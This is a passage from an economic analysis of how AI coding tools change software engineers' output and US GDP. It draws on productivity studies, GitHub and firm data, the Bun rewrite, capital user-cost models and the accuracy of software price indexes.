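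Free open-source software is the hardest case for the formula. Companies use it constantly, but Hulten's theorem relies on prices to show what a little more of something is worth, so a price of zero would wrongly imply that more open-source software is worth nothing. The BLS survey includes programmers whose employers pay them to maintain free libraries, but not volunteers who do the same work. Fleming argues that BEA's method also neglects the open-source software, imported software and cloud services that companies use as inputs to their own systems. If AI makes volunteers much more productive, any of the four weights will understate the benefit.

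The same is true of people outside the occupation who now write programs with AI. Some of them did no programming before, so their initial weight is zero, and multiplying it by any percentage gain still gives zero. Counting the time they save works better. A financial analyst who spends four hours making a program that saves two hours a week recovers that time in two weeks.

The 10.5 million Americans in business and financial occupations earn about $1 trillion a year, according to BLS data. If writing their own programs saved them a net 5 percent of their time, and they used that time as productively as the rest, the gain would be worth $50 billion, or 0.16 percent of GDP. That is more than half of the 0.3 percent gain from making professional engineers 30 percent more productive. The 5 percent is an invented figure, but it shows that people writing their own programs could matter as much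 as the choice of which computer occupations to include.

### How the weight changes as software gets cheaper

As software gets cheaper, its weight in the economy shrinks if buyers purchase only a little more of it and grows if they purchase a lot more. If software starts at a weight of 2.5 percent and becomes 20 percent cheaper relative to everything else, its weight falls to about 2.2 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and rises to about 3.1 percent with an elasticity of 2.

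Demand for software appears to have been strong since 2017. BEA puts private software investment in 2017 at $383 billion, about 2 percent of the roughly $19.6 trillion GDP, compared with 2.5 percent in 2025. Over those eight years, the price of software fell by 12 percent while the general price level rose by 29 percent, making software about a third cheaper in relative terms. The quantity of software investment more than doubled. BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index* shows that it rose another 5 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

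If the lower price were the only reason for this growth, the elasticity would be about 1.6. But companies also moved to the cloud, the pandemic pushed shops and offices online, and firms have recently been buying software to use AI. These changes would have raised spending even at a constant price, so the true elasticity could be well below 1.6. Errors in the price index would also change the estimate.

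The weight in the formula should be software's share of GDP at current prices, which is 2.5 percent. Inflation-adjusted figures can exaggerate how much that weight has grown. Fleming reports that software rose from 1.2 percent of real GDP in 2007 to 3.6 percent in 2023, and dividing BEA's inflation-adjusted figures for 2025 also gives 3.6 percent. BEA warns against measuring an item's relative importance this way when its price has changed rapidly compared with other prices. The adjusted figures value today's software at 2017 prices, when software was relatively more expensive.

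Cloud spending further complicates the comparison. Fleming notes that BEA includes software subscriptions in prepackaged software, but Bontadini and colleagues point out that companies increasingly buy computing and software together as a service. The accounts may treat these purchases as running costs rather than investment, so a company that moves to the cloud could use more software while its recorded software investment falls.

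Engineers' pay may not rise with software spending. Software spending could rise from 2.5 to 3 percent of GDP while engineers' share of it falls from 40 to 30 percent because companies pay AI providers to do more of the work. The pay weight (engineers' pay as a share of GDP) would then fall from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, even though demand for software is strong. Bontadini and colleagues make a similar distinction between AI replacing labor across the economy and AI replacing labor in the production of software and AI itself.

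So far, forecasters do not seem to expect the pay weight to collapse. BLS projects that the number of software developers and testers will grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, much faster than employment as a whole, and AI as Normal Technology also predicts that the occupation will survive coding agents. If engineers' pay keeps pace with GDP per worker, growth of 10 percent would raise their weight from 1 percent to at most 1.1 percent. An estimate for the next decade depends far more on whether the starting weight is based on pay or sales than on a change of that size.

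## How much more software engineers produce with AI

Besides a weight, an estimate needs a figure for how much more engineers produce with AI. A developer who uses AI might write a feature in half the time, write twice as much code that week, release the same number of new versions that year, and gain no users. A researcher who measured only one of these might report a gain of 100 percent or no gain. Time per task and code written are the easiest to measure, but software released and software used are closer to what the rest of the economy gets.

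### Speed on single tasks

The early experiments tested autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave it to a random subset of their developers. Cui and colleagues pooled the results for 4,867 developers and found that those who used the tool completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent.

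At Microsoft, only 44 percent of developers started using the tool in the first 29 weeks. If 44 percent of a company's engineers become 26 percent more productive and the others don't change, its engineers as a whole become about 11 percent more productive. An estimate for the whole economy needs this kind of average across users and non-users, not the gain for users alone.

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. It asked 16 experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), though the developers believed AI had made them faster.

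That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

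The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's view that the true gain was larger than measured, though it doesn't show how much larger.

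People who use AI report far bigger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked them about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI, depending on the wording of the question.

An example from METR (2026) shows why speed and value differ. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four changes to a program, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for the program changes. The old day's work now takes six hours, which is a gain of 33 percent. But the engineer uses the spare time to make eight program changes instead of four. Without AI, the new day's work would have taken 12 hours, which looks like a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value is between the two, because the extra changes are useful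 but were not worth making before. It is 41 percent by METR's formula for value. These three results match the labor-saved, direct and logarithmic methods for GDP, applied to one person's day.

The gap widens as AI gets faster. In METR's example, if AI makes program changes that were originally slow five times as fast, the speedup is 67 percent on the old work and 200 percent on the new work, and value rises by 124 percent. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick.

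Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were not a random sample.

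### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that receive a task and return a proposed change.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who was active at the same point in the previous year. This avoided comparing adopters with developers whose AI use was undetected. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because developers tend to experiment a lot in the first few weeks.

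| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

The rows add up to roughly the 180 percent for commits and 30 percent for releases mentioned earlier, and 50 percent for projects. The total for releases leaves out autonomous agents because Demirer and colleagues had no good way to isolate the agents' contribution, so 30 percent is probably an underestimate for someone who uses all three.

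Developers may also adopt a new tool just before a busy period. To see how much this mattered, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, was followed by a lasting 23 percent rise. Docker may have caused some of that rise, but even if all of it were bias, it would explain only a small part of the 109 percent rise for interactive agents.

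A bigger problem for an economic estimate is that the study counts every developer's percentage gain equally, however much they produce. If a hobbyist goes from one commit a week to two and a professional goes from 20 to 22, their average gain is 55 percent, but together they produce only 14 percent more. The most active quarter of developers in the study gained 21 percent from autocomplete, 62 percent from interactive agents and 7 percent from autonomous agents. These gains add up to 90 percent, half the headline figure for commits. Full-time engineers, whose pay determines the weight in the formula, are probably more like this group than like occasional contributors.

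The figures for releases cover only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before adoption, a smaller and more selective group. About one in six of the Claude Code users met that condition. Releases also range in size from a single correction to a year's work, so counting them understates the gain if AI lets developers put more into each release.

A blog review with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), criticizes the idea that work moves through orderly stages from lines of code to releases, because programmers move back and forth and a single commit can change fifty files. This is a fair objection to the order of the stages, but it matters less for the comparison between code and releases, which doesn't depend on exactly what happens in between.

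### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code does very little to make up for a shortage of people to review it and decide what to do with it. The elasticity in the GDP table instead measures how readily buyers switch to software when it gets cheaper.

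Take a team that writes code and reviews it, with half the weight on each. This means that 1 percent more code, with no more reviewing, initially gives half a percent more finished software. If AI multiplies the amount of code by A while the amount of reviewing stays the same, then:

finished software after ÷ before = [0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is calculated from the elasticity of 0.25, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles, A^(−3) is one-eighth, the sum in brackets is 0.5625, and the team finishes 21 percent more software. As A grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so even unlimited code gives only 26 percent more finished software. Going from ten times as much code to a million times as much adds practically nothing.

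Demirer and colleagues give the same formula and the same 26 percent in their appendix, but they use the weight of one-half only as an illustration. The weight that best fits their data is 0.75. There are also five steps between a line of code and a release, so one has to apply the formula five times.

| Increase in code | One step, weight 0.5 | One step, weight 0.75 | Five steps, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
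| 30% more | 11% | 19% | 5% |
| Twice as much | 21% | 43% | 8% |
| Ten times as much | 26% | 59% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 59% | 9% |

With the fitted numbers, a tool that wrote unlimited code and did nothing else would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Autocomplete raised them by a similar 10 percent, but Demirer and colleagues chose the numbers to fit autocomplete. The result for interactive agents is more informative, with releases rising 20 percent, about twice as much as faster coding alone could achieve in the model. If the model is roughly right, interactive agents also made the later steps easier, perhaps by summarizing changes for reviewers.

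The 26 percent figure also holds only if nobody moves from coding to reviewing. If engineers spend half their time on each and AI takes over all the coding, they can spend twice as long reviewing. The same formula then gives 2.5 times as much finished software as before, instead of 1.26 times. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort fixed to keep the model simple, and acknowledge that developers would adjust in practice. But the releases they measured already reflect any adjustment within 30 weeks. Either developers moved little time from coding to the later steps, or the move takes longer than that to increase releases.

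### Code review in 718 companies

GitHub's public projects include a lot of volunteer work. Chen and Stratton studied companies instead, using data from Jellyfish, a firm whose software helps managers track their engineering teams' work. The data cover 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, and include code, project records and calendars. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. The comparison works if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths, which is plausible because how quickly a company approves a new tool often depends on its legal and security checks.

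After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code, made 20 percent more commits and opened 23 percent more pull requests. The gains from earlier AI assistants were between 5 and 12 percent, and only the gain in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton then counted how many tasks and larger projects the firms marked as finished. They found small increases that were not statistically significant, and for agents they could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The count would have missed some of the gain if each task had become bigger, so they used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

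The paper's explanation is that agents create more work for reviewers. After adoption, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This differs slightly from the example with a fixed amount of reviewing, because if the new code has more mistakes, each change also takes more of the reviewers' time, and part of the gain from faster coding is lost in review.

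The limit of 12 percent applies to each firm's output, not to its output per engineer. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in the number of engineers, but could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent. If output had risen by 12 percent while the number of engineers fell by 13.8 percent, each engineer would be producing 30 percent more. It's unlikely that both changes were that large, but the study doesn't rule out a gain of more than 12 percent in output per engineer.

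The coding gains in this study are far smaller than those on GitHub, partly because the study counts everyone at a firm that adopts AI, including engineers who hardly use it. This is an advantage for estimating GDP, because the weight also includes those engineers' pay.

### Software that people use

Demirer and colleagues tracked new software in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline, while the number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. These counts don't measure use, and a new app adds little to the economy if nobody uses it.

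Total use of new software didn't rise. The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same or fell, even as the number of new apps grew. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Many of the additional apps seem to have found almost no audience. They may be worse than earlier apps, or people may have no more time to look for new apps than before. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

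This is weaker evidence about the whole economy than it may seem, because it covers only new apps and misses improvements to existing ones. It also misses software that companies write for themselves or order from a contractor, which makes up about half of private software investment and never appears in an app store. A hospital's scheduling program, for example, may have only two hundred users and still save the hospital a lot of money.

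### What the measures imply for GDP

With engineers' pay at 2 percent of GDP, as in the earlier examples, the logarithmic rule gives very different answers for different measures:

| Measure of the gain | Gain | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Commits on GitHub | 180% | 2.1% |
| Commits, most active quarter of developers | 90% | 1.3% |
| Projects on GitHub | 50% | 0.8% |
| Releases on GitHub | 30% | 0.5% |
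| Finished tasks in firms, upper limit | 12% | 0.2% |

With the more realistic weight of 1 to 1.6 percent, the figure is 0.3 to 0.4 percent for releases and 1 to 1.6 percent for commits. Readers of the estimate by Blumenfeld and colleagues should check whether its productivity gain is more like the one for releases or the one for commits.

Evidence up to March 2026, when the code data in both large studies end, suggests that AI raises engineers' output of finished software by between zero and about 30 percent. For an average engineer at an average company, the gain seems more likely to be in the lower half of that range. The 30 percent figure applies to people who chose to use the tools, and it adds up gains from developers who adopted different tools in different years.

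### Will the bottlenecks last?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compare software engineering to a sandwich. People decide what to build, build it, then check it and take responsibility for it. AI has made the middle layer, building, much thinner, but they argue that the outer layers will remain even if AI becomes much more capable.

They argue that a company gains no advantage from a decision that its competitors can also hand to AI. They expect people to move on to harder decisions as AI takes over simpler ones, and software to become more complicated. They also point out that laws already hold companies liable for what they sell, and that societies can choose to strengthen such rules. They cite a study of developers who let researchers record their work with agents. Only 44 percent of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers'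 commits, and commits left almost entirely to AI introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of human work. The developers had volunteered, so they may not be typical.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that even instant and perfect coding would change little from here, but part of their evidence leaves this open. In the studies they cite, developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. If AI did all of that work and developers could use the freed time equally well on everything else, output would rise by 10 percent at the low end and 156 percent at the high end. Their point about responsibility is also stronger for some software than for other software. A hospital will probably want a person to be responsible for its medication system for a long time to come, but it may not care who reviewed the program that books its meeting rooms.

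Demirer told MIT Sloan that people still have to do some technical and mechanical tasks because AI isn't good at them yet. Better models could remove this obstacle without any change in the law or in who makes decisions.

The same GitHub data contain some evidence that agents are removing bottlenecks. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while autonomous agents also prepare pull requests, and their effect on pull requests (72 percent) was more than twice their effect on commits. Among the first developers to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits leveled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. These developers already had months of practice, so the new model is a more likely cause than growing skill. If later models help as much with reviewing and testing, the gap between code and releases should narrow, but the data end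 too early to show whether it has.

The research group Epoch AI looked at 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used three AI models to estimate how long each change accepted into the shared code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors finished more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Because the estimates cover only accepted changes, they measure something closer to finished work than a count of lines does. Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also varied considerably between models. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

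### The Bun rewrite

The rewrite of Bun in May 2026 shows how much agents can do when conditions are good. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by the tool's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how Claude agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising the agents, while Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year.

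Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it on three files. After that, up to 64 agents at a time worked on all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that would have released the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. The first full draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it compiled, meaning the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. The agents then worked through the errors and failing tests. Sumner read their output and, when something went wrong, changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

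Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17 and that, as one would hope with a rewrite, hardly anyone noticed the change apart from a slightly faster start on Linux.

No person could have carefully reviewed a million new lines in 11 days, so agents did most of the work that caused delays in Chen and Stratton's firms. But nobody had to decide what the new program should do, because the old one already did it. Bun also had a test suite with about a million checks, written in a third language so that it worked on both versions. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, most of the outer layers of the sandwich were in place before the agents started. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with and has to write its own tests.

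The saving in money is also smaller than the saving in time. If "a small team" means four engineers, the rewrite took 11 days of an engineer's work instead of about 1,040, which would make the supervising engineer nearly a hundred times as productive. But the AI would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Four engineers at the average US pay of about $140,000 would have cost $560,000. Including 11 days of an engineer's pay, the rewrite cost a little under a third as much as it would have without AI. Total factor productivity counts computing as an input along with labor, so by that measure the gain is roughly threefold.

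Even threefold is too high as a measure of value, because Sumner wouldn't have spent a year on the rewrite. The plan had been to reduce memory errors with stricter rules for writing Zig, which would have been less effective but much cheaper. The benefit of the rewrite should be measured by how much it improves on that plan, not by the wages of a team nobody was going to assign to it. The rewrite somewhat resembles METR's Cadillac tasks, although fewer crashes are clearly worth having.

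This project shows that agents can write and review half a million lines of code well enough for a widely used product, which one could reasonably have doubted before 2026. But one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail, and few people publish detailed accounts of rewrites they abandoned. Sumner also had unusual advantages. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before the public could.

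The gain also depends on how much of engineers' work resembles the Bun rewrite. If 5 percent of their work were translating well-tested programs, and AI made all of it free, the labor saved would be worth 0.1 percent of GDP, with engineers' pay at 2 percent of GDP. The share of such work could grow if companies write more thorough tests so that agents can check their own work, though someone would still have to decide what the tests should require.

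## Cheaper software as cheaper capital

Much software is capital that firms use for years, but the calculations so far treat it as a good that is used up within the year, like bread. When software gets cheaper, firms hold more of it, which makes their workers more productive. This gain adds to the one from producing software with less labor. Hulten's theorem leaves out this second gain because it holds the economy's capital fixed.

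### The long-run formula

Suppose a hospital is considering a software program that costs $100,000. It wants a 5 percent return on its money, and the program loses a third of its value each year, so owning it costs about $38,000 a year. Economists call this the user cost. The hospital should buy the program only if it is worth more than that a year. If the price falls to $80,000, the user cost falls to about $31,000, and programs worth between $31,000 and $38,000 a year become worth buying.

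To see what this does to the whole economy, economists often use a growth model in which output depends on software (S), other capital such as buildings and machines (K), labor (L), and general know-how (A):

Y = A × S^a × K^b × L^(1−a−b)

Here a is software's share of income and b is the share of other capital. In this model, firms always spend the same fraction of their income on each input. If the price of software (p) falls relative to other prices, then in the long run:

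- Firms hold more software, because it is cheaper and because output has grown: Δ ln S = Δ ln Y − Δ ln p
- They expand other capital in line with output: Δ ln K = Δ ln Y
- Labor and know-how don't change, so output grows only because capital does: Δ ln Y = a × Δ ln S + b × Δ ln K

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives:

Δ ln Y = a ÷ (1 − a − b) × (−Δ ln p)

The long-run change in log output equals the fall in the log price of software times software's share of income, divided by one minus the income share of all capital.

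Suppose that software earns 4 percent of income, all capital including software earns 34 percent, and software becomes 20 percent cheaper. The log price of software then falls by 0.223. Multiplying this by 0.04/0.66, the ratio of software's share of income to the share that doesn't go to capital, gives a rise in output of about 1.35 percent. About 0.9 percentage points of this come from firms holding a quarter more software. The rest comes from the higher output, which makes it worthwhile to hold more capital of every kind.

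The immediate gain is smaller. Before firms have built up their stock of software, GDP rises only because the same people produce more software. Software investment is 2.5 percent of GDP, so if the whole price fall comes from higher productivity, this gain is 2.5 percent times 0.223, or about 0.56 percent. It continues in the long run and adds to the 1.35 percent, which counts only what people make with software and not the new software itself. The total long-run gain in GDP is therefore about 1.9 percent. Which figure is comparable to the estimate by Blumenfeld and colleagues depends on whether that estimate holds capital fixed.

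Software's short life makes the adjustment fairly quick. If firms keep spending the same amount after a 20 percent price fall, they get 25 percent more software each year, but their stock grows only as new programs replace old ones. If a third of the stock becomes obsolete every year, firms complete 70 percent of the adjustment in three years and 87 percent in five. For buildings that lose 3 percent of their value a year, only 14 percent of the same adjustment would be complete after five years. The part of the gain that depends on more buildings and machines therefore takes much longer.

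A short life also makes it less costly to buy software while its price is still falling. If the hospital expects the $100,000 program to cost 6 percent less next year, buying now costs it another $6,000, which raises the user cost from about $38,000 to $44,000. For a building of the same price that loses 3 percent of its value a year, the same expectation would raise the user cost from $8,000 to $14,000. (In the user-cost formula in *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini and colleagues subtract the expected price decline, but their own definitions imply that they should add it.)

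### What if firms want only a little more software?

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means firms spend the same share of income on software after the price falls. Bontadini and colleagues estimated the elasticity between software and all other inputs at 0.39. They used data on nine broad industries in 12 countries, mostly in Europe, and compared how prices and spending changed in 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. The growth in US software investment since 2017 would imply an elasticity of about 1.6 if falling prices were its only cause, which is unlikely.

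The table applies these elasticities to the same example, with a 20 percent fall in price. Like the 1.35 percent figure, its output figures exclude the direct gain from producing more software.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software held | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | +10% | +0.7% | +1.3% |
| 1 | +27% | +1.4% | +1.4% |
| 1.6 | +46% | +2.1% | +1.5% |

The gain in output triples from the top row to the bottom row, while the gain in wages hardly changes. Even if firms want little additional software, they save money on the software they would have bought anyway, and competition passes most of that saving on to workers. Firms also spend less on replacing old programs, which leaves more of the output for other uses. A low elasticity therefore reduces the gain in GDP more than the gain in living standards.

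The estimate of 0.39 may be too low for the long run, because firms often have to reorganize work before they can use more software well. It also comes from a period before AI coding tools. Still, the estimate is a reason to treat 1.35 percent as optimistic for the first few years.

### From engineers' productivity to software prices

A 20 percent price fall would require a large gain in engineers' productivity. If AI makes engineers 30 percent more productive, the labor needed for a given amount of software falls by 23 percent. But a software company also pays for servers, offices, sales staff and the AI itself. If engineers account for half of its costs and nothing else changes, its total costs fall by 11.5 percent. Even if the company passes on the whole saving to customers, the long-run gain in output is about 0.74 percent, compared with 1.35 percent for a 20 percent price fall. For the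 software to become 20 percent cheaper, the engineers would have to become 67 percent more productive.

The evidence on finished software suggests smaller gains. Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12 percent in the number of tasks firms finished after adopting agents. If engineers became 12 percent more productive and accounted for half of costs, software would become about 5 percent cheaper, and output would rise by a third of a percent in the long run.

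Engineers may account for much less than half of costs. Fleming estimated that labor made up only about 15 percent of the costs of companies' IT departments between 2015 and 2021. At that share, a 30 percent gain in productivity would lower a department's costs by 3.5 percent. This probably understates the full effect, because IT departments also buy software from other companies, whose engineers use AI too.

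Profit margins can also keep prices from falling. If a supplier's costs drop by $8 for every $100 of software it sells, a rival may force it to lower its price. But a bank that has trained thousands of employees to use one system can't easily switch, so the supplier may keep the $8. The economy still gets the direct gain, because the workers the supplier no longer needs can produce something else. But the bank has no new reason to buy more software, so the additional long-run gain doesn't happen. AI could also make it easier for the bank to write a replacement itself, however, and if the supplier took that threat seriously, its price could fall by more than its costs.

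### Software's part in US growth since 2017

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much software has added to US growth. It divides the economy into an upstream sector, which produces software and other knowledge that businesses use for years, and a downstream sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. A carmaker's software team counts as upstream and its assembly line as downstream.

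In this framework, software raises labor productivity in two ways. The "production effect" is TFP growth in making software, multiplied by the software industry's share of value added. The "use effect" is growth in software capital per hour worked, multiplied by that capital's share of income. These are the two parts of the 1.9 percent in the illustration.

Between 2017 and 2024, the software industry made up 6.3 percent of the US nonfarm business economy, and its TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year. The production effect was 0.37 percentage points a year. Software capital earned 6.9 percent of income, and the amount of it per hour worked grew by nearly 10 percent a year, for a use effect of 0.67 points. The two effects together accounted for half of the 2 percent annual growth in labor productivity.

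The 6.9 percent is higher than the 4 percent in the illustration because it includes research and development on software, which is a separate category in the US national accounts. The two categories each make up about half of the total, so 4 percent is reasonable for what the accounts call software.

It's harder to say how much of this growth came from AI. Bontadini and colleagues treat software's contribution as a sign of AI's impact, partly because it sped up after 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They acknowledge that a definitive answer would need more research. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and software already accounted for about half of productivity growth between 2012 and 2017, contributing 0.4 of 0.8 points. Its contribution more than doubled after that, but so did overall growth. Carollo and colleagues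 trace the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI, which is a more convincing explanation for most of these years.

According to Bontadini and colleagues, steam added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, because steam engines were still rare. Its contribution reached 0.29 points a year only by the middle of the 19th century. A given percentage gain from AI matters more from the start, because the software industry already exists and companies can often install better software on computers they already own.

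### A projection of 1 percentage point a year

Bontadini and colleagues also project how much AI could add to annual growth in labor productivity in the long run:

added growth = (upstream share of output + upstream capital's share of income ÷ labor's share of income) × upstream productivity advantage

The upstream productivity advantage is how many more percentage points AI adds to annual TFP growth upstream than in the rest of the economy. The use effect in this formula is the same as in the illustration, except that the price of software falls every year instead of once.

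For the United States, they set both upstream shares at 15 percent, labor's share at 60 percent and the advantage at 2.5 points. This gives a production effect of 0.38 points and a use effect of 0.63, or about 1 point a year. Their results for other assumptions vary a lot:

| Upstream share | Advantage of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
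| 10% | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The 15 percent includes research, design, marketing and other lasting business knowledge as well as software, so the projection of 1 point assumes AI speeds up all of this work. For software alone, a better guide is the 5 percent row, which gives a third of a point a year.

The advantage of 2.5 points is also uncertain. Annual TFP growth was 2.1 points higher in the software industry than in the nonfarm business economy between 2012 and 2017, and 4.7 points higher between 2017 and 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole increase to AI, although most of it came before programmers had AI agents. If AI were responsible for 1 point of the increase, the gain through software would be 0.13 points a year. The advantage could also be larger than 2.5 points, because agents have improved so much since 2024.

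In the earlier illustration, software became 20 percent cheaper once. If AI instead made software's relative price fall an extra 2.5 percent each year, the extra decline would reach 20 percent in about nine years. To keep adding to growth after that, AI would have to keep making software cheaper at the same rate. The model doesn't show how long the economy would take to reach the projected growth rate.

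A country that imports all its software would get the use effect but not the production effect, so its gain would be about 40 percent smaller. For Europe, Bontadini and colleagues expect a gain of only about 0.3 points a year, mainly because they assume a smaller upstream sector and an advantage of just 1 point.

### How well do official statistics measure software prices?

All these growth figures depend on price indexes. If spending on software rises by 10 percent and the price index falls by 2 percent, statisticians conclude that firms bought about 12 percent more software. If the price actually fell by 6 percent, firms bought about 17 percent more, and the software industry's productivity grew faster than the statistics show.

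BLS collects prices from software publishers. When a new version has many new features, BLS tries to exclude the part of any price rise that pays for the improvements. According to Fleming, it asks the publisher what the improvements cost to develop and divides this by the number of copies of the old version sold. If new features cost $2 million and the publisher sold 100,000 copies, BLS treats $20 of the new price as payment for better quality.

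This method could make the index overstate software prices when AI makes development cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of the same features to $1 million, BLS would allow only $10 for them, although users benefit from them just as much.

BEA assumes that the BLS index misses some quality improvement, so for prepackaged software it lowers the index by another 3.2 percent a year. That correction is fixed, so it doesn't increase when quality improves faster.

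BEA values own-account software by what it costs to produce, so recorded spending falls when AI lets a company write the same software with fewer programmers. A price index should correct for this. BEA builds its index from software publishers' prices and programmers' wages, with an allowance for rising productivity, but Fleming notes that the allowance is a fixed annual average. If spending falls by 23 percent and the index by only 2 percent, the company's measured software output will fall by about a fifth even though it wrote the same software. A sudden gain from AI could therefore look like a slump in software investment.

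Fleming estimated how fast the price of what companies' IT departments produce was changing by subtracting the departments' productivity growth from the change in their input prices. Between 2015 and 2021, input prices fell by 4.3 percent a year and productivity rose by 2.1 percent a year, so the estimated price of their output fell by 6.4 percent a year. The official software price index fell by only 2 percent a year, a gap of 4.4 percentage points.

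This is good evidence that the official index is inaccurate, but the gap is less certain than it looks. Fleming's index covers everything an IT department uses, including computers and network equipment, which make up about 40 percent of its capital. Most of the gap comes from using the yearly cost of this capital instead of software purchase prices. Fleming also had to assume that developers in IT departments become more productive at the same rate as those in the software industry. Between 2010 and 2015, prices rose 0.7 percent a year by this method, while the official index fell 1.7 percent a year. Over the whole period from 2007 to 2021, the gap averaged 2.4 points.

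Other research supports the direction of the result. Fleming cites estimates by the economists David Byrne and Carol Corrado that software prices fell 3.5 to 5.5 percent a year, depending on the period, between 1994 and 2014.

Correcting the 4.4-point gap would add only about 0.1 points to annual GDP growth, because new software makes up around 3 percent of GDP and most of what people make with it is already in the statistics. For example, if a bakery's ordering program is better than statisticians think, correcting their estimate doesn't change how much bread the bakery sells. The correction would attribute more of that bread to software and less to the bakery's own TFP.

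### When firms rent their software and computing

Cloud services make it harder to see where software capital is used. If a company rents computing by the hour from Amazon instead of buying a server, statisticians record the payment as a running cost, and the capital belongs to Amazon.

Many software subscriptions still count as investment by the customer, because they give roughly the same rights as a program on a disc once did. International accounting rules revised in 2025 confirm this for licenses of a year or more. But according to Bontadini and colleagues, the new rules don't treat pay-as-you-go services as investment, and many companies buy AI that way.

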